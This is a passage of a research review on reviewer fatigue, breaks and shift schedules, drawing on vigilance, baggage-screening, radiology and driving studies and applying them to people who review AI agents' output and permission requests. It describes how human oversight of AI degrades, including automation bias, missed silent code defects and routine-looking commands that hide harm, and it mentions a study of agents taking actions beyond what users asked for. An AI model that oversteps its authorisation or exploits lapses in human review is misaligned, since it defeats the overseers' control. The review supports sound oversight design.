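| During the interruption | Change in measured sensitivity (A′) | Change in response time |
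|---|---|---|
| Rest with a countdown | +0.053 | −12 ms |
| Remembering letters | +0.024 | +4 ms |
| Watching for a rare letter | +0.004 | +25 ms |
| Remembering the positions of dots | −0.011 | +18 ms |
| More ovals | −0.043 | +41 ms |

Rest was the only activity after which accuracy (A′) and response time both clearly improved. Across all the students, A′ had fallen from 0.900 to 0.865 before the interruption, and response times had risen from 505 to 554 milliseconds. After resting, students averaged an A′ of 0.913, slightly above the starting level, but they regained only about a quarter of the lost speed. A′ can rise when people merely become more willing to report, so accuracy may not have recovered as fully as it appears.

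Helton and Russell predicted the order of the five activities. They expected rest to be best, remembering letters to come second because it makes the least use of the abilities needed to watch for ovals, and more ovals to be worst. Only two of the 120 possible orders fitted this prediction, and both measures produced one of them. This is less impressive than it sounds because, under nearly every account of the decline, rest should help most and more of the same task should help least. The other three activities can fall in six orders, and two of those fit the prediction. The part of the prediction that could distinguish depletion from rival accounts therefore had a one in three chance of coming true by luck.

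*Disrupting monotony while increasing demand* (Ralph, Onderwater and colleagues, 2016) found more benefit from other work. It compared people who watched continuously with people who rested in the middle and people who switched to a different, demanding visual task. Both the rest and the demanding task reduced the slowing of responses. Other people who tried both tasks rated the demanding one as harder but less boring. The benefit from the demanding task is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of depletion, which implies that hard work in the middle of a watch should leave people worse off.

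The two teams' results agree more than their conclusions do. Helton and Russell's students also slowed down less after any other activity than after continuing with the ovals, even when the activity used the same spatial abilities. Almost any change seems to help people respond faster than if they had carried on. The evidence that a change reduces missed targets is weaker. In Ralph's experiment, the three groups detected targets equally well, so neither the rest nor the demanding task gave any advantage.

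### Breaks for baggage screeners

In *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) tested breaks on a task much closer to real inspection. According to Buser's later thesis, 71 professional screeners spent an hour looking for guns, knives and bombs in X-ray images of cabin bags. One group took a 10-minute break after every 20 minutes of screening, and the other worked without breaks. Everyone did the test twice, several weeks apart, once with a threat in half the bags and once with a threat in one bag in eight.

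Performance did not fall over the hour in either group. Breaks had no significant effect on hits, false alarms, the criterion or sensitivity, which the researchers measured with a version of d′ that allows the two bell curves to have different widths. Sensitivity rose slightly after the first 20 minutes, perhaps because the screeners were getting used to the test.

When threats were rare, screeners adopted a stricter criterion during the first 20 minutes and then kept to it, but their criterion became looser when threats were common. The researchers had told them how common threats would be, but the screeners apparently had to experience it before they adjusted fully. This fits Craig's idea that observers learn the prevalence as they go, and a break would do little to reverse a shift that comes from learning.

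The experiment shows that screeners can work for an hour in these conditions without a detectable loss in performance. It can't show whether breaks would help screeners whose performance was declining. It also had limited power to detect small effects. The researchers scored only the first 24 images in each five-minute block, so that everyone was scored on the same images. In the test with fewer threats, this left about 12 scored threats per screener in each 20-minute period. Even in that test, one bag in eight contained a threat, which is far more than screeners see at work, and no lives depended on the answers.

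Screeners who worked without breaks did report more distress at the end than those who took breaks, though not more worry or less engagement. Timing may explain part of the difference, because the group with breaks had worked only 20 minutes since its last one. Distress still matters to people who do this job every day, and Buser suggests that it could harm performance in the long run. In her field study, screeners who worked longer sessions did not report more distress, but they were free to stop when they felt tired.

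*Work design for airport security officers* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019) compared three break schedules in an hour-long test with 72 students, who had no professional experience of the task. The students looked for a gun or knife in X-ray images of bags. Some had two five-minute breaks, some had two 10-minute breaks, and some could take breaks whenever they liked. Half of the students also had an automated aid, which they could set to give no help, to signal a possible threat or to point to its location. Performance did not differ between the three schedules.

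The experiment can't show whether breaks are necessary, because every student either had breaks or could take them. The results suggest only that the choice between these schedules doesn't matter much over an hour. Even that conclusion is tentative, because each schedule was tested on about 24 students.

### The European 20-minute rule

European Union rules limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray viewing, followed by at least 10 minutes away from the images, so a screener can spend at most two-thirds of a shift at the screen. Buser explains that screeners can spend those 10 minutes on a break or working at another position, for example searching bags by hand or helping passengers prepare their bags.

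The origin of the 20-minute limit is uncertain. Buser believes it probably comes from laboratory studies of vigilance, in which performance often declines after 15 to 20 minutes, but her only source is a conversation with an airport security expert. She and her colleagues found no clear evidence from baggage screening to support the limit. The question is more pressing now because many airports want to move screeners to quiet rooms away from the checkpoint, and changing places every 20 minutes would then waste time on walking back and forth.

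The evidence for the rule is mostly indirect. In Meuter and Lacherez's airport records, detection fell over sessions of up to 30 minutes when screeners handled many images, and Latscha's team found a tiny decline even within sessions of about 20 minutes. Breaks also reduced distress in Buser's experiment. A missed bomb could kill hundreds of people, so a regulator might reasonably accept some inefficiency to avoid even a small decline in detection.

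Two findings count against the 20-minute rule. Screeners in the laboratory showed no loss over an hour, and screeners in Buser's field study who were allowed longer sessions caught the same share of threats as those who stopped after 20 minutes. Buser also describes a laboratory study by Ghylin and colleagues (2007) that followed screeners for four hours. By the fourth hour they detected fewer threats, but they also raised fewer false alarms and worked faster, and their measured sensitivity (A′) had not fallen. The researchers did not report changes within each hour, so the study can't show whether 20 minutes is a sensible limit. It does suggest that screeners eventually miss more threats, even if they can still recognise them.

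Buser recommends more flexible sessions and suggests that regulators consider 30 to 40 minutes. That seems reasonable for screeners who have a manageable load and can stop early. The case for a longer limit is weaker at busy checkpoints, because detection has fallen under high load. Much of the evidence also comes from one network of researchers, since Schwaninger is an author of both break experiments and the field study.

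### Choosing a schedule for reviewers

No participants in these experiments had to read and judge text, so the results can't be used to set an exact schedule for a team that reviews AI output. They offer some guidance on each of the schedule's four properties.

How long reviewers should work before a break depends on which task the review resembles. A break after half an hour prevented a large loss in detection when signals were brief, but professional screeners managed an hour without a break when bags stayed in view. An AI output also stays in view, which supports the longer work block, but a screener may judge several hundred bags in an hour while a reviewer gets through 30 long documents. It isn't clear whether the limit should be in minutes or in items. A team without its own data could reasonably start with 30 to 40 minutes and adjust from there.

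The best length for the break itself is even less certain. McCormack found more improvement after longer interruptions, but Chavaillaz and colleagues found no difference between five- and 10-minute breaks. Longer breaks may also have a drawback. When 71 people did an hour-long listening task with rests of one, five or 10 minutes, their reaction times improved more after longer rests but then worsened more steeply. Jenkins's results with 30-second interruptions suggest that frequent short breaks could be an alternative that takes less time. None of these experiments made the comparison most useful to a manager, between one long break and several short ones with the same total time.

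There is better evidence about what to do during the break. Complete rest helped Helton and Russell's students most, followed by a task with little in common with the main one. This suggests that a walk or a cup of coffee would help a reviewer more than reading email. People should also know when the break will end. Helton and Russell argue that rest sometimes fails to help because people don't know when they will have to start again, so waiting becomes another vigilance task.

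It is hard to tell whether reviewers should choose their own breaks, because people who choose when to stop may also stop more or less often, and for longer. A fair test would pair each reviewer who chooses with another who gets the same breaks at the same times. If the reviewers who chose did better, the choice itself would explain the difference. Chavaillaz's students did no worse when they chose their own breaks, but a paid reviewer with a queue to clear has more reason to put off a break than a student in an hour-long experiment. Setting a maximum time between breaks but letting reviewers stop sooner, as in Buser's field study, would allow for that.

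## What do long shifts and night work add?

Long shifts and night work add a decline that builds up over hours and days, and a ten-minute break is unlikely to remove much of it. The evidence comes mainly from studies of workplace injuries and radiologists' errors. The radiology studies are the better guide to review work, although their estimates of the size of the decline differ.

### Accumulated work, time awake and the body clock

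Accumulated work includes the hours already worked in the shift and the shifts already worked that week. People also get sleepier the longer they stay awake. Their daily rhythm of alertness makes them sleepiest in the early morning, even if they slept during the day. A break interrupts the work, but it doesn't replace lost sleep or change this rhythm.

Hamann, van Klaren and colleagues (2026), in *The state of the art in assessing mental fatigue in the cockpit*, similarly distinguish mental fatigue, which breaks can reverse, from sleepiness, which they can't. Chong and Baldwin (2021), in *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, also treat lack of sleep as a separate cause of fatigue from monotony and mental load. They suggest that connections between brain cells strengthen during waking activity until deep sleep rebalances them, and that this build-up, rather than a depleted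 resource, makes long mental work tiring. The build-up can hardly explain the whole vigilance decrement, because Norman Mackworth's observers recovered fully after a half-hour break without sleeping, but it might explain a slower decline that persists through breaks.

The fast and slow declines can also make each other worse. Aquino, Shah and Kaplan (2025) write in *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* that sleep-deprived people become more impaired the longer they spend on a task. This would fit the NORAD experiment, in which detection fell with time on task only on the midnight shift.

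### Lapses after sleep loss

The psychomotor vigilance task is a common test of how sleep loss affects attention. Signals appear on a screen at random intervals, and the person presses a button as soon as they see one. The signals are obvious, so the task requires almost no judgement. Researchers usually count a response slower than half a second as a lapse.

Hamann and colleagues describe the test as highly sensitive to lapses caused by sleep deprivation. People who are short of sleep fail to respond promptly to a signal they could not mistake for anything else, which a stricter criterion can't easily explain. Some lapses may be microsleeps, which Aquino and colleagues describe as a few seconds of involuntary sleep, often with the eyes open and without the person noticing. But long mental effort also increases lapses on the test, so a poor score alone doesn't show that someone needs sleep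 rather than a break.

Nor does the score give a miss probability for review work, because the document is still on the screen after a lapse.

### Injuries since the last break

Tucker, Folkard and Macdonald (2003), in *Rest breaks and accident risk*, examined three years of accident records from a large engineering company where employees worked in two-hour periods separated by breaks. The risk of an accident was about twice as high in the last half hour of a period as in the first (relative risk 2.08, 95 percent confidence interval 1.73 to 2.43). The risk fell almost to its starting level after every break, whether it lasted 10, 15 or 45 minutes.

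The steady rise did not appear in later data. In *The Impact of Rest Breaks on Temporal Trends in Injury Risk* (2006), Tucker, Lombardi and colleagues analysed 4,645 injuries at two engineering sites. They also interviewed people who had injured a hand at work, including 407 whose injury happened within 90 minutes of a break or the start of a shift. In both sets of data, risk rose from the first half hour to the second and then mostly levelled off or fell. The researchers suggest that the 2003 result may be a special case, because machines largely set the pace in those jobs.

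Another possible reason the hand injuries levelled off is that people who took a break after an hour could not be injured in the third half hour of continuous work. With fewer people at risk, the injury rate could have risen even though the number of injuries stayed constant.

In both papers, the rise after a break was about the same on day and night shifts. If sleepiness had caused the rise, it would probably have been steeper at night. Tucker and colleagues therefore suspect other causes, such as monotony, stress or changes in risk-taking. This supports treating time since the last break separately from night work.

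### Risk over the shift and the week

Folkard and Lombardi (2004), in *Toward a "Risk Index" to Assess Work Schedules*, pooled studies of accidents and injuries to estimate how the schedule itself affects risk. They used only studies in which the danger of the work seemed constant or the researchers had corrected for changes in it, because some factories save longer, safer production runs for the night.

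| Feature of the schedule | Compared with | Increase in risk | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon shift | Morning shift | 18% | 8 data sets |
| Night shift | Morning shift | 30% | 8 data sets |
| Fourth night shift in a row | First night shift | 36% | 7 studies |
| Fourth day shift in a row | First day shift | 17% | 5 studies |
| 10-hour shift | 8-hour shift | 13% | 4 studies |
| 12-hour shift | 8-hour shift | 27% | 4 studies |

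The figures for long shifts are averages over the whole shift, so they understate the risk at the end. If the first eight hours have an average risk of 1 and all twelve average 1.27, the last four must average (12 × 1.27 − 8) / 4, or about 1.8. In the twelfth hour alone, the estimated risk was more than double the average for the first eight. These estimates don't control for breaks, and people in the twelfth hour of a shift have usually been awake longer.

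Folkard and Lombardi added the increases together to score whole schedules, setting a week of five 8-hour day shifts at 1.00. Six 8-hour nights in a row scored 1.44, about the same as four 10-hour nights or two 12-hour nights. The allowance for breaks is the weakest part of the index because it relies only on the 2003 study and extends that study's straight-line trend beyond the two hours it covered.

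### The Fatigue and Risk Index

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, published a spreadsheet for the same purpose. According to HSE's *Fatigue and Risk Index Calculator* (2017), users enter the start and end of each shift, the commuting time, and details of the job and its breaks. The spreadsheet then combines the effects of the preceding shifts, the length and timing of the current one, and the type of work and breaks.

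The fatigue / risk index produces two scores. The fatigue score runs from 0 to 100 and gives the percentage chance of severe sleepiness, which HSE's *The development of a fatigue / risk index for shiftworkers* defines as 8 or 9 on a nine-point scale where 9 means fighting sleep. The risk score compares the chance of an accident with the average for a rotation of two 12-hour days, two 12-hour nights and four days off, so a score of 2 means twice that average. Because this rotation already includes long shifts and nights, a score of 1 does not represent the risk for a rested person on an ordinary day shift.

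The risk score peaks near midnight, while fatigue tends to peak about five hours later, so a schedule that avoids the sleepiest hours may still include the hours with the highest accident risk. HSE advises users to check both scores.

The index is unsuitable for day-only work, which rules it out for many review teams. It uses group averages and can't account for individual differences or for many differences between jobs. HSE withdrew it from its website in June 2021, partly because it depended on an old version of Excel and partly because some people had used it to justify schedules that clearly needed changing. People who already have the spreadsheet and understand its limits can still use it, mainly to compare schedules.

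### Why accident rates are not miss probabilities

Multiplying a reviewer's miss probability by one of these risk figures does not give a reliable estimate. A relative risk of 2 would turn a miss probability of 60 percent into 120 percent, which is impossible. Even when the probabilities are small, the calculation assumes that accidents rise in proportion to errors. Folkard and Lombardi regard accidents and injuries as a relatively direct measure of human error, but accidents can rise faster than errors. If an accident happens only when two people independently make a mistake, accidents double when each person's error rate rises by 41 percent (1.41 × 1.41 is about 2).

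The accident studies also compare injuries per period of work rather than per item, so a tired worker who slows down could have fewer accidents per hour while making more mistakes per item. Injury counts also depend on what workers report. At one site, recorded injuries fell sharply in the last half hour of the shift, probably because workers didn't want to stay behind to report minor ones.

Many factory injuries also come from a badly timed or careless movement, which is unlike overlooking an error in a document. The accident data are a good reason to suspect that reviewers get worse late in a long shift or at night, but they can't show by how much. Reliability methods that borrow fatigue multipliers from accident data have the same problem.

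### Accuracy after a day or night of reading

Radiology provides more direct evidence. Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues (2010), in *Long radiology workdays reduce detection and accommodation accuracy*, asked 40 radiologists and trainees to look for fractures in 60 bone examinations, once before a day's work and once after. Half of the examinations showed a fracture.

Accuracy fell from 0.885 to 0.852, measured by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a reader finds a random image with a fracture more suspicious than a random one without. Under the usual assumption of two equal bell curves, d′ fell from about 1.7 to 1.5. A stricter criterion, meaning that readers demanded more evidence, can't by itself explain the drop because it would leave the area unchanged. The readers' eyes also focused less accurately after work, which may explain part of the loss.

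Hanna, Zygmont and colleagues (2018), in *The Effects of Fatigue from Overnight Shifts on Radiology Search Patterns*, tested 12 radiologists near the end of a nine-hour day shift and again after a nine-hour night shift. The radiologists had done a similar amount of work before each test, so any difference probably came mainly from lost sleep and the time of day.

| | Late in a day shift | After a night shift |
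|---|---|---|
| Fractures missed | 56 of 180 (31%) | 72 of 180 (40%) |
| False alarms | 4 of 60 (7%) | 7 of 60 (12%) |
| Average viewing time | 24.8 s | 35.9 s |

Misses and false alarms both rose. If all the responses are treated as one reader's, d′ fell from about 2.0 to 1.4 while the criterion stayed near 0.5. These figures are imprecise because there were few false alarms, but the pattern differs from most studies of shorter watches, in which the criterion became stricter. After a night shift, the radiologists' eyes stopped at 60 percent more points, so they weren't skipping the images, but they took longer to reach the fracture.

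Hanna and colleagues' radiologists also slowed down after a night shift, whereas the mammography readers sped up during a session. Hanna and colleagues suggest that people become impatient at the end of a day but sleepy after a night, although the radiologists may also have taken more care because they knew the researchers were watching. If impatience and sleepiness do explain the difference, a change in reading speed in either direction could be a warning sign for a review team.

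### Errors in real radiology work

Studies of real work give less consistent results. *Radiologists Make More Errors Interpreting Off-Hours Body CT Studies during Overnight Assignments* (2020) is among the more informative because it reports errors as a share of the scans read. It covers 10,090 scans read by 32 radiologists. Errors that affected patients' care occurred in 2.0 percent of daytime scans and 3.0 percent of night scans. The rate was 2.5 percent in the first half of a night assignment and 3.7 percent in the second. Hours worked, time awake and the time of night advance together, so the study can't show which of them caused the increase.

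*Daytime, evening, and overnight* (Zhou, Hanna and colleagues, 2023) compared preliminary reports with the hospitals' final reports for 5.9 million examinations. The rate of major disagreements rose from 0.15 percent by day to 0.23 percent overnight for advanced examinations, but was almost the same for common ones, at 0.13 and 0.14 percent. Night work may therefore do more harm when the judgement is harder, which is a reason to review the most difficult items during the day.

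These rates are far below the probability of missing an important finding when one is present, because most examinations may contain no such finding. If one in ten examinations contained one, and every disagreement were a miss, a disagreement rate of 0.15 percent across all examinations would mean that 1.5 percent of the important cases were missed. The second reader may also overlook the same problem, and that miss would not be recorded as a disagreement.

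*Effect of shift schedule and volume on interpretive accuracy*, a study of 2.9 million examinations, found that the number of major errors peaked between 10 and 12 hours into the shift. That peak could also result from radiologists reading more cases in those hours. Shifts with a major error averaged 119 examinations, compared with 68 for all shifts, but a busier shift has more opportunities for error even if the error rate per case is the same.

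Other studies found no late decline. AuntMinnie's *Could radiologist work overload cause diagnostic errors?* reports Dutch research in which errors did not rise significantly towards the end of the workday. However, radiologists had worked 21 percent harder than usual on days when they made an error. *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* found no significant difference between the hours of the night, but it covered only 993 examinations, 144 of them with disagreements, so it could easily have missed a moderate rise.

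### Rules on working hours

One hospital limits its radiologists to 12 consecutive hours and requires 24 hours of rest before a night shift and 48 hours after it. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* reports that corrections there were no more common at night than by day, and suggests that the rest rules may have helped. But the radiologists handled fewer reports per hour at night, about 20 instead of 26, so the lighter workload may explain the result.

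Air traffic control rosters limit consecutive working days. *Rostering in Air Traffic Control* (Terenzi, Ricciardi and Di Nocera, 2022) lists patterns such as four days on and two off, or six on and three off, and cites a recommendation of at most six working days in a row, followed by at least two days off.

A roster can satisfy that recommendation and still leave people badly short of sleep. In one study that Terenzi and colleagues describe, controllers worked two afternoon shifts, two morning shifts and then a night shift. They slept about eight hours before the afternoon shifts, five before the morning shifts and 2.4 before the night shift. A review team that copied only the limits on hours and days could lose sleep in the same way, so it should also check how much time each change of shift leaves for sleep.

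## What is known about people who review AI output for hours?

People who supervise a machine need breaks and sleep like other shift workers, but they have the further problem that the machine is usually right. In experiments with automated aircraft and cars, within half an hour people became worse at noticing failures. Studies of people who check AI output have mostly covered either a single short session, in which reviewers missed many faults from the start, or many months, during which reviewers approved more and more. Neither kind shows how well reviewers detect faults in the third hour of a shift.

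### Waiting for automation to fail

Laboratory observers usually see many targets in a session, but someone who supervises good automation may wait a long time for one failure. Molloy and Parasuraman reproduced this situation in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), using a flight simulator with tracking, fuel management and engine monitoring tasks. The automation failed once in a 30-minute session. One group did all three tasks, a second only monitored the engines, and a third did a simple visual vigilance task.

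More people caught a failure in the first ten minutes than in the last ten, both among those with three tasks and among those doing the simple vigilance task. People who only monitored the simulator did equally well early and late. Neither exhaustion nor boredom easily explains a decline in both the busiest group and what was probably the dullest one. However, each person had only one failure to catch, so the experiment could have missed a small decline in the group that only monitored.

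Time on task may not be the only cause of vigilance decrement. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh compared automation whose reliability stayed constant with automation whose reliability varied. After about 20 minutes, people were substantially worse at detecting failures of the constant kind. Time alone should have affected both groups equally. The researchers called the difference complacency, meaning that people check a machine less when they see it perform steadily. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently with either kind of automation.

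Both experiments suggest that people supervise worst when they have other work to do at the same time. This applies more to a programmer who answers an AI agent's requests while writing something else than to a full-time reviewer. However, two researchers worked on both experiments, and studies of automated driving are less reassuring about people who only monitor.

### Watching the road in an automated car

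Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton put 22 young adults in a simulated car that steered and kept its speed by itself for 40 minutes. The drivers watched for vehicles stopped dangerously at junctions, which the automation could not detect, and pressed a button when they saw one. According to *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, the drivers detected 30 percent fewer hazards at the end than at the beginning and reacted more slowly. They also found the monitoring demanding and distressing, according to the abstract of the study, *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018).

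The team then tested 60 licensed drivers in four versions of the task, again for 40 minutes. Stopped vehicles appeared 15 or 30 times a minute, on a predictable or unpredictable side of the road, and about one in 19 was dangerous. Detection fell by about 7 percent in the easiest version and about 20 percent in the hardest, but the difference in decline between versions was not statistically significant. Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) reports that even in the first ten minutes, the best detection rate was about 88 percent.

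Most of the loss came between the first and second ten minutes, and false alarms fell as well. Expectation may explain part of this. One vehicle in ten was dangerous during practice, nearly twice the share in the main drive, so drivers probably began by reporting too readily, as Craig's account of probability matching would predict. The researchers argue that drivers also lost sensitivity, but their measure, A′, can't rule out greater caution. The 2018 result is harder to explain by caution, because false alarms stayed level in that study.

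These drivers' performance declined even though monitoring was their only task, unlike that of the people who only monitored the flight simulator. One likely reason is that each stopped vehicle was visible for only a third of a second, a brief signal like the double jump on Mackworth's clock. The experiments are therefore a better guide to watching a fast live system than to reading a document that stays on the screen.

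It is also unclear how much of the decline is due to the automation. In a later experiment by Greenlee and colleagues (2022), drivers with partial automation became worse over time at telling hazards from safe vehicles, while manual drivers showed no change. *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving*, using recordings of brain activity, found two separate losses of attention. One began early in automated driving, apparently because the task seemed undemanding. The other came after prolonged driving, whether or not the car was automated. A reviewer could likewise pay too little attention from the first item and then even less as the shift went on.

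### Accepting the machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists it among several biases that weaken human oversight. Unlike the vigilance decrement, automation bias needs no time to develop, so a reviewer can accept a wrong answer because it is fluent even at the start of a shift.

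Suppose that in the first hour of a session, reviewers catch 80 percent of faults when they judge a document before seeing the AI's verdict, but 60 percent when they see the verdict first. In the second hour, the rates are 75 and 55 percent. Automation bias lowers the detection rate by 20 percentage points in both hours, and time on task lowers it by five. A break could recover the five points but would do little about the other 20. Having reviewers record their own judgement first, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend, would make more sense for those. If the second-hour rates were 75 and 45 percent instead, reviewers would also be relying more on the AI as the session went on.

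An experiment with a coding agent shows how many faults people can miss even without a long shift. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round the agent wrote one correct solution, one with a defect that failed the automatic checks, and one with a "silent" defect that passed them. Participants were told that the checks covered only basic functions, and they could read the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent before handing it in.

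Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round (28 percent) and in 18 of 35 in the second (51 percent). Performance improved with time, the opposite of a vigilance decrement. Feedback on their first three solutions, given between the rounds, may have made participants more careful, and practice may have helped too. Either could have hidden some fatigue. But the low success rate in the first round can't be the result of hours of reviewing.

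Participants rarely knew that they had missed something. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 tasks with an undetected defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Anyone who found a defect also needed time to repair it, so this difference doesn't prove that slower reading finds more defects.

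A visible failure may briefly make reviewers more attentive. People resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with failed checks, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are small, and people were no better overall at catching silent defects after a visible failure than before it, so the pattern needs another test. If it is real, reviewers' attention could depend more on how recently the AI made an obvious mistake than on how long ago they took a break.

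People also let many faults through when approving actions one at a time. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved or refused each action themselves, some left the decisions to an automated reviewer, and some set rules in advance to allow, forbid or ask about each type of action.

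The people with rules set 140 of them, four each, so there were 35 people in this group. Each faced seven of these overreaches, and together they let through 148 of 245, or about 60 percent. Yan reports that people who judged every action blocked 20 percentage points more, so they still let through about 40 percent. Rarity can't explain this, because more than a third of the actions were overreaches, and 18 decisions are too few to make fatigue from long review a likely cause. Some participants may have been happy with an action they had not requested, which Yan's measure counts as a failure.

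### Approval records over months

The closest thing to a long record of real AI review comes from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews of code changes proposed by AI agents. The reviewers were 400 people who had each completed at least ten reviews over about seven months. The table compares each person's earlier and later reviews, except for the number of comments, where it compares the first and last tenths.

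| | Earlier reviews | Later reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Sent back for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Median time from proposal to review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

Yu and colleagues think the best explanation is habituation, meaning that people inspect a change less closely after approving many sound ones. That is plausible, but the records can't show it, because the study didn't measure the code's quality and the agents received updates during the period. If the share of acceptable changes rose by seven percentage points, a perfect reviewer's approval rate would rise by the same amount. Better code would also naturally draw fewer comments, since it needs fewer corrections.

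The comparisons meant to rule this out are not decisive. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same months, so reviewers were not becoming lenient about everything, but the same would happen if only the AI code had improved. Yu and colleagues tried to separate a reviewer's experience from the calendar date, but the two rise together, and half of the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer, which leaves little information to tell them apart.

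Even if the explanation is right, habituation over months is not a vigilance decrement. The average reviewer in the study completed about 29 reviews in up to seven months, fewer than some people do in a day. A night's sleep should remove most of the effect of time on task, but it would not make someone forget months of good experience with an agent. The long delays before later reviews are also weak evidence about attention, because a proposal may sit unread for most of that time.

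Usage logs from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also don't show whether attention declines during a session, because they compare sessions across a user's history. *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an article in The Decoder, reports that new users let the agent act without any approval in about 20 percent of sessions and that experienced users do so more often. These users have decided to stop reviewing individual actions, which is different from failing to notice a bad one.

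### What reviewers report about themselves

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about the permission requests they receive from AI agents and then surveyed a larger group. All the results are self-reports. Of the 107 people who answered the questions about permissions, 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent that they skim them, and 21 percent that they approve by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time.

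One interviewee called checking and approving each request "exhausting", and another described having to click something every ten seconds. These comments suggest a real burden, but "over time" could mean an afternoon or a year. People may also be poor judges of their own decline. Salerno and colleagues suspect that more people had become careless than admitted it, and Dissanayake's participants were confident about work that contained defects.

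Some of the carelessness was selective. Three-quarters of the respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and nearly two-thirds said the same of unexpected requests. Skimming harmless requests to save attention for dangerous ones may be sensible, but a reviewer who does this can miss a harmful request that looks routine.

A high approval rate is weak evidence of fatigue. Salerno and colleagues cite a report that Claude Code users approve 93 percent of permission requests, but if 95 percent of requests are acceptable, a perfect reviewer would approve 95 percent. To identify fatigue, researchers would need to know which requests should have been refused and whether people wrongly approved more of them later in a session.

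Dissanayake's team also interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Several said they checked an AI system closely at first, then less after it had done well. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Some had relaxed deliberately on unimportant work, while others realised only after an obvious error that they had stopped checking. A log of approvals would not show whether a reviewer had chosen to save effort or had lapsed.

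### Proposals for shifts and rotation

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer": supervising AI agents weakens the judgement and skill that supervision needs. They propose three changes to working schedules:

- Enforced breaks would prevent very long sessions.
- Rotation would move people between tasks, or between doing the same task with and without AI.
- Shifts would divide long or high-stakes supervision among several people so that each could rest.

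They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output. If a reviewer misses one, the organisation could give them a break, change their task or retrain them.

The proposals are sensible, but the paper argues for them without testing any. It gives no break length or maximum session length. Much of its evidence concerns skills that fade over a long period of AI use. Doing some of the work without AI addresses that problem better than breaks do, since a ten-minute break can't restore a skill that someone no longer practises. Breaks are better suited to fatigue within a session. Rotation could help with either problem, depending on the next task.

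Missing one planted error is also weak evidence that a reviewer is tired. Even when fresh, a reviewer who catches 80 percent of errors will miss some. If the organisation ordered a break after every miss, many breaks would be due to chance rather than fatigue.

Other policy papers treat overloaded oversight as a known risk. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, includes "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures it examines. This is a reasonable concern where agents act quickly, but saturation can happen in the first minute if there is too much to read, whether or not the reviewer gets worse with time.

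### What oversight law says about working time

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to Mitchell and colleagues, its requirements include being able to monitor for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret outputs, and override or disregard them. They mention no maximum session length or required break, but a summary can't settle the legal question, so an organisation should check Article 14, any official guidance and the working-time rules that cover its staff.

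Mitchell and colleagues complain that governance frameworks contain little about whether people can realistically meet such requirements at every decision. Fatigue is an obvious obstacle. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes an argument by Sterz and colleagues that effective overseers need the power to intervene, enough knowledge, suitable motives and control over their own conduct. Someone who is badly fatigued lacks that control. On that view, an employer could give reviewers the right training and a working stop button and still not have effective oversight at the end of a long night. The argument concerns what oversight needs and does not establish a legal limit on hours.

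### Three kinds of AI review

"Reviewing AI output" covers at least three jobs, and earlier vigilance research applies to each differently. The prevalence entries below are the least certain, because the share of faulty items depends on the system and what the organisation counts as a fault.

| | Approving short actions | Reading long outputs | Watching a live system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | The agent sends requests, but usually waits for an answer | The reviewer decides, within a deadline | The system decides |
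| Item | Often a one-line command | A document, a set of answers or a code change | A continuous stream |
| Time per item | Seconds | Seconds to many minutes | No separate items |
| Prevalence of faults | Probably low for routine requests | Varies widely | Very low if the system is reliable |
| Closest earlier evidence | Airport baggage screening | Mammography and other radiology | The clock test and automated driving |

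Requests to approve short actions come quickly and give reviewers little information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval requests in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. Salerno's interviewee described one request every ten seconds, or six a minute. That is close to the rate above which Meuter and Lacherez found a decline among baggage screeners, who also make a rapid yes-or-no decision about each item.

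The comparison with baggage screening has two weaknesses. First, a command may not reveal the harm it would do, whereas an X-ray shows the weapon. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a routine-looking command that runs a script, which could contain anything. Even a rested reviewer would miss the problem if they saw only the command. Second, airport screeners can't turn off the queue, but some users of coding agents face hundreds of requests in a session and switch to automatic approval. This had happened in 80 of the 290 reports the paper analysed. A reviewer's miss probability doesn't apply to automatically approved actions because nobody reviews them.

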